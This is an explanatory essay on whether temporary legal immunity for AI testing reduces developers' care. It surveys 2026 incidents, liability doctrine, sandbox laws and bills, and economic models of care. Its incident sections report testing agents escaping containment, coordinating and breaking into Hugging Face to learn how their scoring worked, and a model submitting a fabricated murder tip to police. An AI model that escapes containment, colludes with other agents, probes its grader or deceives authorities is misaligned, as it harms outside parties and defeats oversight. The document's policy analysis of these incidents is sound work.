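# Does temporary legal immunity make AI developers less careful during testing?

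## How AI testing can harm outsiders, and what legal immunity would remove

During the testing period before general release, AI developers train a system, repeatedly test it on tasks such as coding or hacking, and sometimes let it work on live websites or with real people. If a test injures someone outside the company, that person can often sue, and public authorities may be able to fine or prosecute the developer. Some lawmakers and companies want to suspend part of this legal liability during testing, or in exchange for reports of what went wrong. The usual worry about such immunity is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss.

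A shield of this kind would matter little if tests never touched anyone outside the company. In 2026 several did.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, meaning they could plan and carry out many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. To learn the full extent of their abilities, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

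According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and took over an application run by a customer of another cloud company, Modal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the public models that its users download, but the company was still checking whether the intrusion had reached partners' or customers' data.

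OpenAI says that an alert on 19 July led it to the break-in, and that its staff linked the break-in to Hugging Face a day later and then told that company. California's attorney general says OpenAI learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. In both accounts, Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Yet one OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, and the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what that meant.

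Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks because the exam contained faulty questions. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, and some noted in their written reasoning that this was outside their assignment. The break-in did not improve their scores. METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text.

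On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also writes that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, and OpenAI contests the suit. Bonta also makes an argument central to the immunity debate, that people and businesses that rely on connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single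 it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

### Two tests that reached public authorities

The reply is somewhat persuasive. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed more in October 2026.

In one case, Anthropic's agents filed 20 applications for temporary US visas on the State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them when the filings were discovered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, described the forms as incomplete and traced them to practice environments that had failed to load.

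In the other case, a Claude model submitted a fabricated tip to a Philadelphia police page that collects tips about unsolved killings. The model reached the page during an automated test on randomly selected websites, the city's police explained in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, identified the model as Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had put that model on general release in 2025, so legal immunity limited to the period before release would not have covered this test.

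Neither episode seems to have done much harm, so they are closer to near misses. But a false witness account can send detectives after an innocent person. The episodes also show that the danger extends beyond tests of hacking ability, since both happened during routine tests of how well AI can use websites.

### The legal cases a developer can face

The main private remedy is tort liability, the duty to pay people one has wrongfully harmed, which those people enforce by suing. Hugging Face and Modal's customer could both bring such a suit. A winning plaintiff collects damages meant to restore its earlier position, such as the cost of investigating a break-in and rebuilding servers. Each side in an American civil case can also demand documents and testimony from the other, so suing gives the plaintiff access to the defendant's files. Since January 2026, a section of California's Civil Code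 has barred developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relies on that section in a suit against OpenAI described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The nonprofit filed its suit, which OpenAI calls "completely without merit", in September, seven weeks before the state filed its own.

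Most tort suits over accidents rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The injured party has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused a loss that courts compensate. A suit over the July break-in would depend largely on the warning signs of late May and whether a reasonable developer would have halted the exam until it understood them. Proving a compensable loss could be just as hard, because American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss without injury or property damage. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that had lost trade because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. Courts may reject a claim for the same reason if a company's loss consists mostly of staff time, in which case immunity would remove a claim that was already weak.

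Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. The injured party still has to sue and prove the harm and its cause. Courts apply strict liability to defective products and to a few unusually dangerous activities, of which blasting is the textbook example. Laboratory tests fit neither category well. Product rules apply to companies that put a product on the market, which the developer of an unreleased model has not yet done. It is unclear whether a judge would treat a test of an AI agent's hacking ability as the same kind of activity as blasting.

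Fines, which lawyers often call civil penalties, are sought by a regulator, an attorney general or, under some statutes, a local prosecutor. They can be imposed even if nobody lost money, and the proceeds go to the government. California's suit is largely of this kind. Bonta relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a doctrine aimed at conduct that endangers the community. Besides penalties, Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender profits and wants a court order changing how it works. An order that slows research could easily cost a developer more than the fine. Alabama's attorney general has gone less far, issuing a subpoena, a compulsory demand for information, in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

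Public prosecutors bring criminal cases and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious offences also require a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness. That makes testing accidents hard to prosecute, because the company will answer that no employee knew what the agents were doing. A person who knowingly files a false police report commits a crime, but it is hard to say who would have committed it in Philadelphia. Criminal and private law overlap in places. California's computer crime statute, which the nonprofit invokes against OpenAI, makes unauthorised access an offence and lets the computer's owner sue for losses.

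### Immunity and regulatory relief

Immunity is a rule that blocks lawsuits for harm that the developer would otherwise have to pay for. Regulatory relief is a promise by public authorities not to fine or prosecute, and it leaves private lawsuits open. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "safe harbor" can mean either. Strictly, that term signifies only that the protection is conditional: it lasts while the developer meets stated duties, such as reporting incidents. A regulatory sandbox, a supervised and time-limited programme in which firms test products under relaxed or specially explained rules, may come with immunity, with relief or with neither. (Engineers also use "sandbox" for the isolated computers in which they run agents, which is a separate matter.)

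In the July case, if a statute had given OpenAI only tort immunity for testing, Hugging Face would have had to bear its own losses. Bonta could probably still have sued for penalties, although OpenAI's lawyers would have challenged the nuisance claim, since nuisance is a tort and a loosely worded immunity might cover it. If California had instead promised regulatory relief, Bonta could not have taken action, but Hugging Face could have sued for whatever losses a court would recognise. Alabama could also have taken action, because one state's promise does not bind another.

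Immunity from private damages suits would also affect a developer's incentives differently from immunity from public penalties. Damages rise with the victim's loss, so they encourage a developer to take the most precautions where the potential loss is largest. Penalties follow a statutory scale, generally up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair practices law, and apply only if an official chooses to act. The visa forms and the false tip caused little loss to sue over, so any legal pressure came from public enforcement, and immunity from private suits would have removed almost none of it.

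Under either shield, the developer keeps its own stake in avoiding accidents, because even if nobody can sue or fine it, it can lose things such as customers, staff and reputation.

### Care and disclosure

Legal immunity could change two kinds of behaviour. One is care, meaning the money, staff time, delay and containment that a developer puts into making a test safer, both before and during it. After the break-in, for example, OpenAI locked away the model chiefly responsible, delayed training runs for its most advanced systems, built more isolated environments, restricted internet access and committed significantly more computing power to monitoring the models' written reasoning. It could have taken several of these steps in June. A cheaper precaution would have been to set aside tasks that no model had solved, or to cap the effort spent on them. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models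 had ever solved 198 of the exam's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. This precaution might have prevented much of the trouble, although METR cautions that it is not always trivial to tell whether a task is impossible.

OpenAI announced these measures in August, before anyone had sued it over the break-in. But it could already be sued, Alabama's subpoena had just gone out, and the company's lawyers could foresee legal action. The measures therefore can't be attributed to concern for its reputation alone.

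The other outcome is disclosure, meaning whether a developer reports an incident, when, and to whom. How much a developer shares can depend on who receives it. OpenAI gave METR, which has no power to fine it, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of agents at work. Bonta, who can seek penalties, complains of receiving "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages in answer to subpoenas. His complaint is one side's account of a dispute, but it fits the idea that fear of liability makes companies guarded. METR's investigators faced a related pressure. They acknowledged that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing.

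Disclosure also depends on care, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic learned of the tip more than two months after the model sent it. Leniency for prompt reports does little to speed disclosure when a company's monitoring misses the event.

### How carefully, and how often

The level of care is how much a party spends on precautions each time it does something risky, and the level of activity is how often, or on what scale, it does it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer runs 1,000 hacking trials a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance that an agent reaches an outsider's computers. It should expect one such escape every ten years. If better containment halves the chance per trial but the developer expands to 20,000 trials a year, it should expect one escape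 a year, ten times as many as before, even though it takes more care with each trial. Testing on this scale is realistic, since according to METR the July exam launched tens of thousands of agents.

The effect of immunity depends on the kind of liability it replaces. In a negligence case, the court examines how the developer ran the trial that went wrong and seldom asks whether it should have run fewer trials. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every escape, so each additional trial adds to the damages it can expect to pay. Immunity removes whichever of these pressures existed before. It may therefore increase the number of trials, which its supporters often want, even where developers take the same care in each one.

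### Less careful than under which alternative?

Whether immunity makes developers "less careful" can depend on the comparison chosen. The natural baseline is the same developer under present law, which allows private suits, penalties and prosecution. That baseline is far from perfectly safe. The Hugging Face break-in happened under present law, without immunity, so ordinary liability did not produce enough care to prevent it. The question is how much further care would fall, if at all, if immunity removed the prospect of paying.

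Other baselines favour one side or the other. Almost any immunity looks lax compared with strict liability for every escape. The same immunity may look prudent if nervous developers would otherwise skip dangerous tests and release models whose abilities they have not measured, because a flaw missed in the laboratory can harm customers later. That developers would skip such tests is a factual claim, and a sponsor who relies on it should have to support it.

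A bill might grant immunity and also require outside monitoring of every high-risk test. Developers could then be more careful than under present law because of the monitoring, even though the immunity made them less careful. Isolating the effect of the immunity requires comparing the bill with present law plus the same monitoring requirement.

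## Reading the proposal: which claims are blocked, for whom and for how long

The name of a bill is a poor guide to what it would do for a developer. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would leave injured consumers free to sue. A bill in Illinois called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act would stop the victims of the largest AI disasters from suing, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The clauses that matter are usually short, and a reader can get most of the answer out of them with five questions:

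1. Which cases does the text block: private suits, fines, prosecution, or some mixture?
2. Whose claims does it block? Customers, bystanders and the officials of other states may all be in different positions.
3. What conduct does it protect? A shield against suits nearly always covers negligence. It may also cover recklessness, which means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk.
4. When does the harm have to happen? Some shields cover only what goes wrong during the test, and others also cover harm that appears later.
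5. What must the developer do to earn the protection, and how can it lose it?

### The laws and bills

Britain's financial regulator popularized regulatory sandboxes about a decade ago. It wanted to let young companies test financial products under lighter rules, and to learn about the products during the tests. More than fifty countries now have sandboxes for financial services, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*.

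Several legislatures have since passed laws creating sandboxes for AI. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. It left the paragraph on liability unchanged, as the side-by-side wordings in the EU AI Act's *Measures in Support of Innovation* show. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) set up that state's programme. Texas followed with Chapter 553 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since January 2026.

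Cruz's bill would add a federal sandbox. According to Legilist's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), it was introduced on 10 September 2025 and referred to committee, where it remained in May 2026.

Other proposals would limit lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use for their clients. Illinois bill SB 3444, summarised in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), covers catastrophes. Policy analyst Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits when customers misuse their models.

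| Text | Private suits | Fines and prosecution | Conduct protected | How long | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 57 (law) | Open | No AI Act fines | Breaches by firms acting in good faith | Limited period before release | Agreed plan, official guidance |
| Utah (law) | Open | Reduced fines, time to fix breaches | Whatever the agreement lists | 12 months, at most 36 | Safeguards, audits, adequate funds |
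| Texas (law) | Open | No state charges or penalties under waived rules | Breaches of waived rules | 36 months, extendable | Risk plan, quarterly reports |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Open | No enforcement of waived federal regulations | Breaches of waived regulations | Two years, renewable up to ten | Risk assessment, incident reports |
| RISE Act (bill) | Blocked when a professional used the AI for a client | Prosecution open, civil penalties arguable | Negligence, but not recklessness | No end date | Published technical documents |
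| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | Blocked for catastrophes | Prosecution probably open, civil penalties arguable | Negligence, but not recklessness | Until overlapping federal rules | Published safety protocol and report |
| Ball (proposal) | Blocked for misuse by others | Open | Negligence, but not gross negligence | While certified | Private certification, yearly audits |

### Sandboxes mostly leave private suits open

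A company in a European sandbox remains liable for any damage its experiments cause to third parties. If it keeps to the plan it agreed with the authorities and follows their guidance in good faith, they cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act. The protection extends to fines under other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on how to comply. The Brussels AI institute FARI (2025) points out that the Act does not expressly allow exemptions from its rules, and that its flexibility comes from limiting sanctions. The rules therefore still bind the company. A supervisor can suspend the test, and an injured person might still cite a breach in court.

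Texas goes further by waiving the rules themselves. The attorney general may not bring charges, and state agencies may not impose fines or revoke licences, for breaches of a waived rule during the testing period. The state will not waive its bans on certain AI uses, such as systems built to incite self-harm. The chapter does not bar private suits, but a waiver could make them harder to win. American plaintiffs can often establish negligence by showing that the defendant broke a safety rule, and a plaintiff in Texas might not be able to do this if the state had waived the rule.

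In Utah, a company negotiates an agreement with the state's AI office and the relevant agencies. The agreement can give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty, or reduce its fines, but any law it does not expressly waive or modify still applies. Under the statute, the state is not responsible for claims and damages arising from a test, a provision that would serve little purpose if nobody could bring such claims. The original version let an agreement specify when a company had to pay restitution to users, but the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) removed that item.

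Cruz's bill is more explicit about private claims. The draft quoted in the Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* forbids waiving any existing consumer right to seek actual damages or a court order. While a waiver lasts, a company that keeps to its agreement would be safe from civil and criminal enforcement of the waived regulations. The waiver could cover almost any federal agency's regulations, as Lawfare explained, but not federal statutes or state laws. In *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*, the law firm Steptoe counted companies' exposure to private claims among the bill's shortfalls and noted that drafting changes could still remove it.

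### Bills that would block the suits themselves

Under the RISE Act, if a doctor relied on a false answer from an AI product and a patient was harmed as a result, the patient could not sue the developer if it had met the bill's conditions. The patient could still sue the doctor. The bill therefore moves part of the liability to professionals, who may know much less than the developer about why the product failed.

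The Illinois bill would cover "critical harms", which PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million, so it probably covers OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

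Under either bill, a shield against "liability" could block more than claims for damages. The penalties California wants from OpenAI are civil, as damages are, so a developer could argue that immunity from civil liability also blocks a state's penalty case. The RISE Act makes that argument easier because it overrides "any claim arising under State law" over a covered error. A drafter who wants to preserve public enforcement should say so in the text.

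California's SB 813 took a milder approach. Its original 2025 version would have given developers certified by a state-licensed private body an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. The victim could still sue, and the developer would have to prove that it qualified for protection. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is weaker still, because the victim can overcome it with evidence that the developer was careless. Both of these, as well as outright immunity, can be called a "safe harbor".

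### Whose claims, and over what harm

The clause in Cruz's draft that protects private suits refers to consumers. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's consumer when the agents broke into its servers in July, so the clause might not have covered its suit. Its negligence claim would have survived anyway, because it rests on state law, which the bill cannot waive. The clause also mentions only actual damages and court orders, not punitive damages or the fixed sums that some statutes award without proof of loss.

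SB 3444 would shield developers only from claims over very large harms. The July break-in resembles the bill's second kind of critical harm, because the agents acted on their own and their conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it. But the damage was far less than $1 billion, so Hugging Face could still have sued in Illinois.

Ball suggests a version of the proposal in which developers would have full protection for incidents below, say, $500 million in property damage. Above that figure, they would have only a presumption in their favour or no protection. This would keep some liability for the worst outcomes, whereas the Illinois bill removes liability for those outcomes and keeps it for smaller accidents.

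A state's immunity law also offers limited protection against claims brought in other states. An agent that escapes onto the internet can damage computers anywhere, and American courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened. A business harmed in Indiana might therefore sue there under Indiana law, even if Illinois had granted the developer immunity. Developers who want reliable immunity need a federal law. Ball also prefers a federal law, because it would set a single standard nationwide.

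### Negligence, gross negligence and recklessness

Both the RISE Act and SB 3444 withhold immunity from reckless developers. Victims would find that exception hard to use, because they would have to prove what the people responsible knew. A jury might well find OpenAI negligent for missing the warning signs of late May. It would be much harder to prove that anyone consciously accepted the risk of an attack on an outside company, and without that proof the immunity would stand.

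Ball would also withdraw protection for deceit and for gross negligence, an extreme lapse in care that courts usually place between ordinary negligence and recklessness. That would give victims of a badly run operation a better chance in court.

The RISE Act's definition of "error" includes false or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Failure to guard against foreseeable harm is the core of a negligence case, so the bill protects developers against the suits that ordinary law would most readily allow, as well as suits over accidents no one could foresee.

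Sandbox laws define protected conduct differently, by naming the rules that officials will not enforce. A company in a European sandbox can lose its protection from fines by departing from its plan, even if it was not reckless.

### Harm during the test and harm afterwards

A careless act, the injury it causes, the victim's discovery of it and the lawsuit can all fall on different dates. Suppose an agent copies passwords in the last month of a test and a criminal uses them a year later. The developer is protected from liability for that loss if the law covers acts committed during testing, but not if it covers only harm suffered during testing. Texas uses the date of the violation, so its relief from state penalties would still apply after the programme ends to anything done during it.

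"Testing" can also include deployment and last for years. A European sandbox covers a limited time before a system goes on the market. A participant in Texas may "test and deploy" its system for up to 36 months, possibly with ordinary consumers among its users, and the state may extend that period for good cause with no stated maximum. Utah allows 12 months and, since its 2026 amendment, two 12-month extensions instead of one. The SANDBOX Act would grant two-year waivers that could be renewed four times, for a total of ten years, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*.

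The RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 are not temporary in this sense. Both mainly concern models already in use, and neither has a fixed end date, though SB 3444 would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. SB 3444 might cover an accident in the laboratory, but its conditions assume a release, since the developer has to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report before the model comes out. It is unclear whether the bill would protect the developer if a model escaped before the report was written.

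Truby, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications*, argue for sandboxes as a complement to strict liability. They worry that strict liability would in effect ban the development of "black box" systems, whose workings are hard to inspect and test. According to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023), their sandbox would postpone the question of liability until after successful testing.

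A person injured during the test might only have to wait before suing, in which case the developer still expects to pay. Or strict liability might begin only with the released product, with no other liability before then, in which case the developer has temporary immunity and the victim bears the loss. The word "successful" is also a problem, because a test that injures someone may never count as a success. A bill based on this idea would need to specify which law governs injuries during the test and whether the deadline for suing is paused in the meantime.

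Tran (2025), in *Who Foots the Bill?*, argues that a government that takes an active part in a sandbox shares responsibility for what happens there, and proposes a state-backed fund that compensates victims without requiring proof of fault. This would answer the complaint that immunity leaves victims with nothing. The fund's effect on the developer's care would depend on whether the developer contributed to it, and whether that contribution rose after an accident.

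### What the developer has to do in return

The RISE Act would mostly require documentation. Before release, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the product, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known limitations. After discovering a new and material way the product fails, it would have 30 days to update these documents. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only for later harm caused by the missing update, and a patient might struggle to prove the causal link.

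SB 3444 also relies on the developer publishing a safety protocol. The protocol must describe its testing procedures, risk thresholds and protection of unreleased models, among other things, though the developer may black out trade secrets. The developer can instead qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI or agreeing to let a federal agency examine its models. PPC Land found an exception that waives the protocol requirement when the developer does not reasonably foresee any material difference between a new model and one it has already assessed. The developer makes this judgement itself, and its immunity may depend on it.

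Sandboxes generally involve more supervision. Utah audits participants regularly, requires a plan for monitoring risks and can end an agreement at any time for any reason. It also requires participants to have enough money to meet their obligations during testing, which supports the private suits that the law still allows because suing a company that cannot pay achieves little. Texas requires quarterly reports on performance, risk reduction and user feedback, but its statute has no separate duty to report an accident promptly, whereas Cruz's bill requires incident reports.

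### Ball's exception for escapes during testing

Under Ball's proposal, one of the most developed for shielding AI companies, the government would license private bodies to set safety standards and inspect developers. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would be protected from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models. If a private body proved negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and every company it had certified would lose protection. This threat is meant to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient inspector.

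The argument for the shield starts from the wide range of things people can do with AI. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and Ball thinks it would be just as wrong to hold AI developers liable for whatever their customers do. Ball also distrusts courts to set safety standards. Judges and juries have no particular expertise in AI, similar injuries can bring very different awards, and only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims.

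Ball does not extend this reasoning to accidents in the laboratory. An electricity company may owe damages if it neglects its power lines and they start a fire, even though it is not liable for customers who misuse electricity. In Ball's example, if an OpenAI model escaped from a secure test and began defrauding people on the internet, OpenAI "could and likely should face tort liability". The safe harbor would not cover this case, or one in which a model escaped while the company was using it internally.

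The distinction is sound because a developer chooses the tasks, safeguards and internet connection in its own tests, but not what millions of customers do. The case for protecting developers from other people's misuse therefore gives little support to immunity for testing. Ball mentions a weaker alternative, which would presume that developers took reasonable care and would apply to all tort claims. This could cover a testing accident, although the victim could still win by proving carelessness.

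### The political dispute in 2026

OpenAI supported SB 3444, while Anthropic opposed it. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified that inconsistent state requirements could create friction without making AI much safer. A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. OpenAI also told Politico that it wanted a consistent framework with penalties for non-compliance similar to those in California and New York. Combining the bill with such penalties would reverse the usual sandbox bargain by keeping public penalties for breaking safety rules while blocking lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe.

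Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has promoted bills in New York and Rhode Island to increase developers' liability, told Politico that companies need the threat of liability to make them worry about catastrophic risks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which opposes the bill, cited a poll in which 90 per cent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The finding comes from a campaigner, and respondents might have answered differently if asked about conditional immunity, but it still suggests that the bill would be hard to defend in public.

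PPC Land reported that the bill was in a Senate committee in April 2026, with a deadline of April 24. By then its sponsor, the Democratic senator Bill Cunningham, was backing away from its central provision. He wrote to Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief and that Illinois would continue to hold companies responsible for negligence.

The same questions apply to the industry's other requests. *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), by the law professor Zephyr Teachout, lists federal preemption of state laws, a regulator solely for AI, and immunity from antitrust law. Teachout thinks these requests share a wish to escape ordinary law, including tort. But none of them would necessarily block an injured person's suit. Antitrust immunity would let competitors coordinate, but Hugging Face could still sue over a break-in,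 and a new regulator could operate alongside the courts.

The request for preemption deserves the most attention because most American tort law is state law. A federal act that overrode only state AI statutes would still allow ordinary negligence suits, but one that overrode all state law on AI development could abolish many of those suits without using the word "immunity". In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, arguing that AI development crosses state borders.

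Teachout argues that liability already deters companies every day, partly because investors avoid products that could bring large damages. The examples of car safety and warnings on medicines make this plausible, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from lawsuits. Teachout also wants many independent enforcers, including state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, in case the industry captures a federal regulator. Ball fears that a single badly reasoned court decision could set American AI development back by months. They disagree mainly about whether courts or specialist bodies should set the standard of care, which matters most for models already on the market.

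Members of both parties in the US Senate have pressed for more liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they want to make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to combat cyberattacks by rogue agents.

### Relief from fines is not immunity from suit

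The most common misreading of these texts is to mistake relief from fines for immunity from lawsuits. The Texas sandbox provisions restrain only the attorney general and state agencies, so someone injured by a participant's test could sue immediately. But the Texas Legislature describes the sandbox as a way for companies to obtain "legal protection", which a reader could take to mean that nobody can sue a participant.

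A company that mistook such relief for immunity from lawsuits might buy too little insurance, and a critic who made the same mistake might predict carelessness even though the law had not reduced developers' liability for damages. The mistake could also lead people to treat a sandbox's good safety record as evidence that tort immunity is safe, even though the sandbox's participants could be sued throughout.

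## Working out how much care a developer takes with and without liability

Economists have a standard way to predict how much care people take under different liability rules. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) starts with someone who can make an accident less likely by spending money on precautions. If they spend x, the probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, but by less with each additional dollar. If an accident would cost them T, their expected total cost is x + p(x)T, and someone who wants to keep costs down will choose the x that minimizes it.

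For an AI developer, T consists of its own stake and whatever share of other people's harm it has to pay for. Immunity from suits reduces the second part to zero and leaves the first unchanged. The basic model, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980), omits the injurer's own stake, so it predicts that injurers who face no liability to strangers take no care at all. Anyone who expects an immune developer to stay careful therefore has to argue that its own stake is large.

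### A worked example

Suppose a developer is planning a risky series of tests (all figures here are invented). Without precautions, the tests have a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident. Spending x million dollars on precautions lowers that chance to p(x) = 0.10e^(-x/2), so every further $1.4 million halves it. An accident would do $100 million of harm to outsiders and cost the developer $30 million in lost business and reputation.

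The developer keeps adding precautions until the last dollar spent reduces its expected losses by one dollar. On this curve, the risk p falls at a rate of p/2 per extra million spent. If the developer stands to lose T million, its expected losses therefore fall by pT/2 dollars per extra dollar spent. Setting that equal to one gives p = 2/T, so the developer chooses a lower risk when it has more to lose.

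If the developer has to pay for all the harm, T is 130 and the chosen risk is 1.5 per cent. In practice some victims never sue, some cannot prove their case and some settle for less than they lost. If the developer expects to pay only 30 per cent of the harm, T is 60 and the risk is 3.3 per cent. Under immunity T is 30 and the risk is 6.7 per cent, twice as high as under the partial liability it replaced. The change makes the developer $1.4 million better off on average. It makes outsiders $4.3 million worse off, because accidents happen twice as often and nobody compensates them.

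Immunity raises the risk less when a developer has more to lose. If the developer's own stake is 130, the risk rises only from 1.25 to 1.5 per cent.

| Own stake | Share of outside harm paid | T | Safety spending | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | All | 130 | 3.7 | 1.5% |
| 30 | 30% | 60 | 2.2 | 3.3% |
| 30 | None (immunity) | 30 | 0.8 | 6.7% |
| 130 | All | 230 | 4.9 | 0.9% |
| 130 | 30% | 160 | 4.2 | 1.25% |
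| 130 | None (immunity) | 130 | 3.7 | 1.5% |

The effect of immunity thus depends on how well liability worked before and how large the developer's own stake is. In this example, immunity multiplies the risk by 1 + D/S, where D is the damages the developer expected to pay after an accident and S is its own stake. The risk doubles in the first case (1 + 30/30) and rises by 23 per cent in the second (1 + 30/130).

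Exactly how much immunity raises risk depends on how risk falls as the developer spends more on precautions. If risk fell in inverse proportion to spending, the same immunity would raise risk by 41 per cent in the first case instead of 100 per cent. If the only useful precaution were a single package, such as a fully isolated set of computers, immunity would either change nothing or lead the developer to drop the package.

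### The cliff edge in negligence

The calculations so far assume that the developer pays a share of the harm from every accident, as it would under strict liability with imperfect enforcement. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below the standard the court sets. Suppose the court sets the standard at $3.7 million of precautions, the level that minimises the combined cost to the developer and outsiders. A developer whose own stake is 30 owes no damages if it meets this standard, and its precautions and own expected losses total $4.2 million.

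The developer complies with the standard if ignoring it would cost more than complying. If careless developers pay 40 per cent of the harm on average, ignoring the standard costs at least $4.5 million, so the developer complies and the risk is 1.5 per cent. If they pay only 20 per cent, ignoring the standard costs as little as $3.8 million, so the developer ignores it and accepts a risk of 4 per cent. The two options cost the same when careless developers pay almost exactly 30 per cent of the harm on average.

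A negligence rule can therefore produce full care even when victims recover well under half of their losses. Shavell explains that a developer's expected liability jumps from zero to a large sum when its care falls below the legal standard, so damages can be somewhat less than the harm and still induce the right level of care. Immunity does the most harm when enforcement is just strong enough to make developers meet that standard. In the example, immunity would raise the risk from 1.5 to 6.7 per cent, even though most of the victims' losses already went unpaid under liability.

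Courts' mistakes can also lead developers to take too much care. A developer that fears a judge will underestimate its precautions may take more than the standard requires. Some of the care that immunity removes could then be wasteful. This is a reasonable argument for immunity, but it applies only to developers that already take more care than a sensible court would require.

Negligence liability has little influence on precautions that a court cannot easily assess. A judge can determine whether a test ran on isolated computers much more easily than whether the company should have spent more over the previous five years on inventing better isolation. Shavell notes that if the legal standard leaves out research into safety technology, companies will tend to invest too little in it. Immunity from negligence suits would not reduce such research much, because those suits do little to encourage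 it.

### Tests that would not otherwise take place

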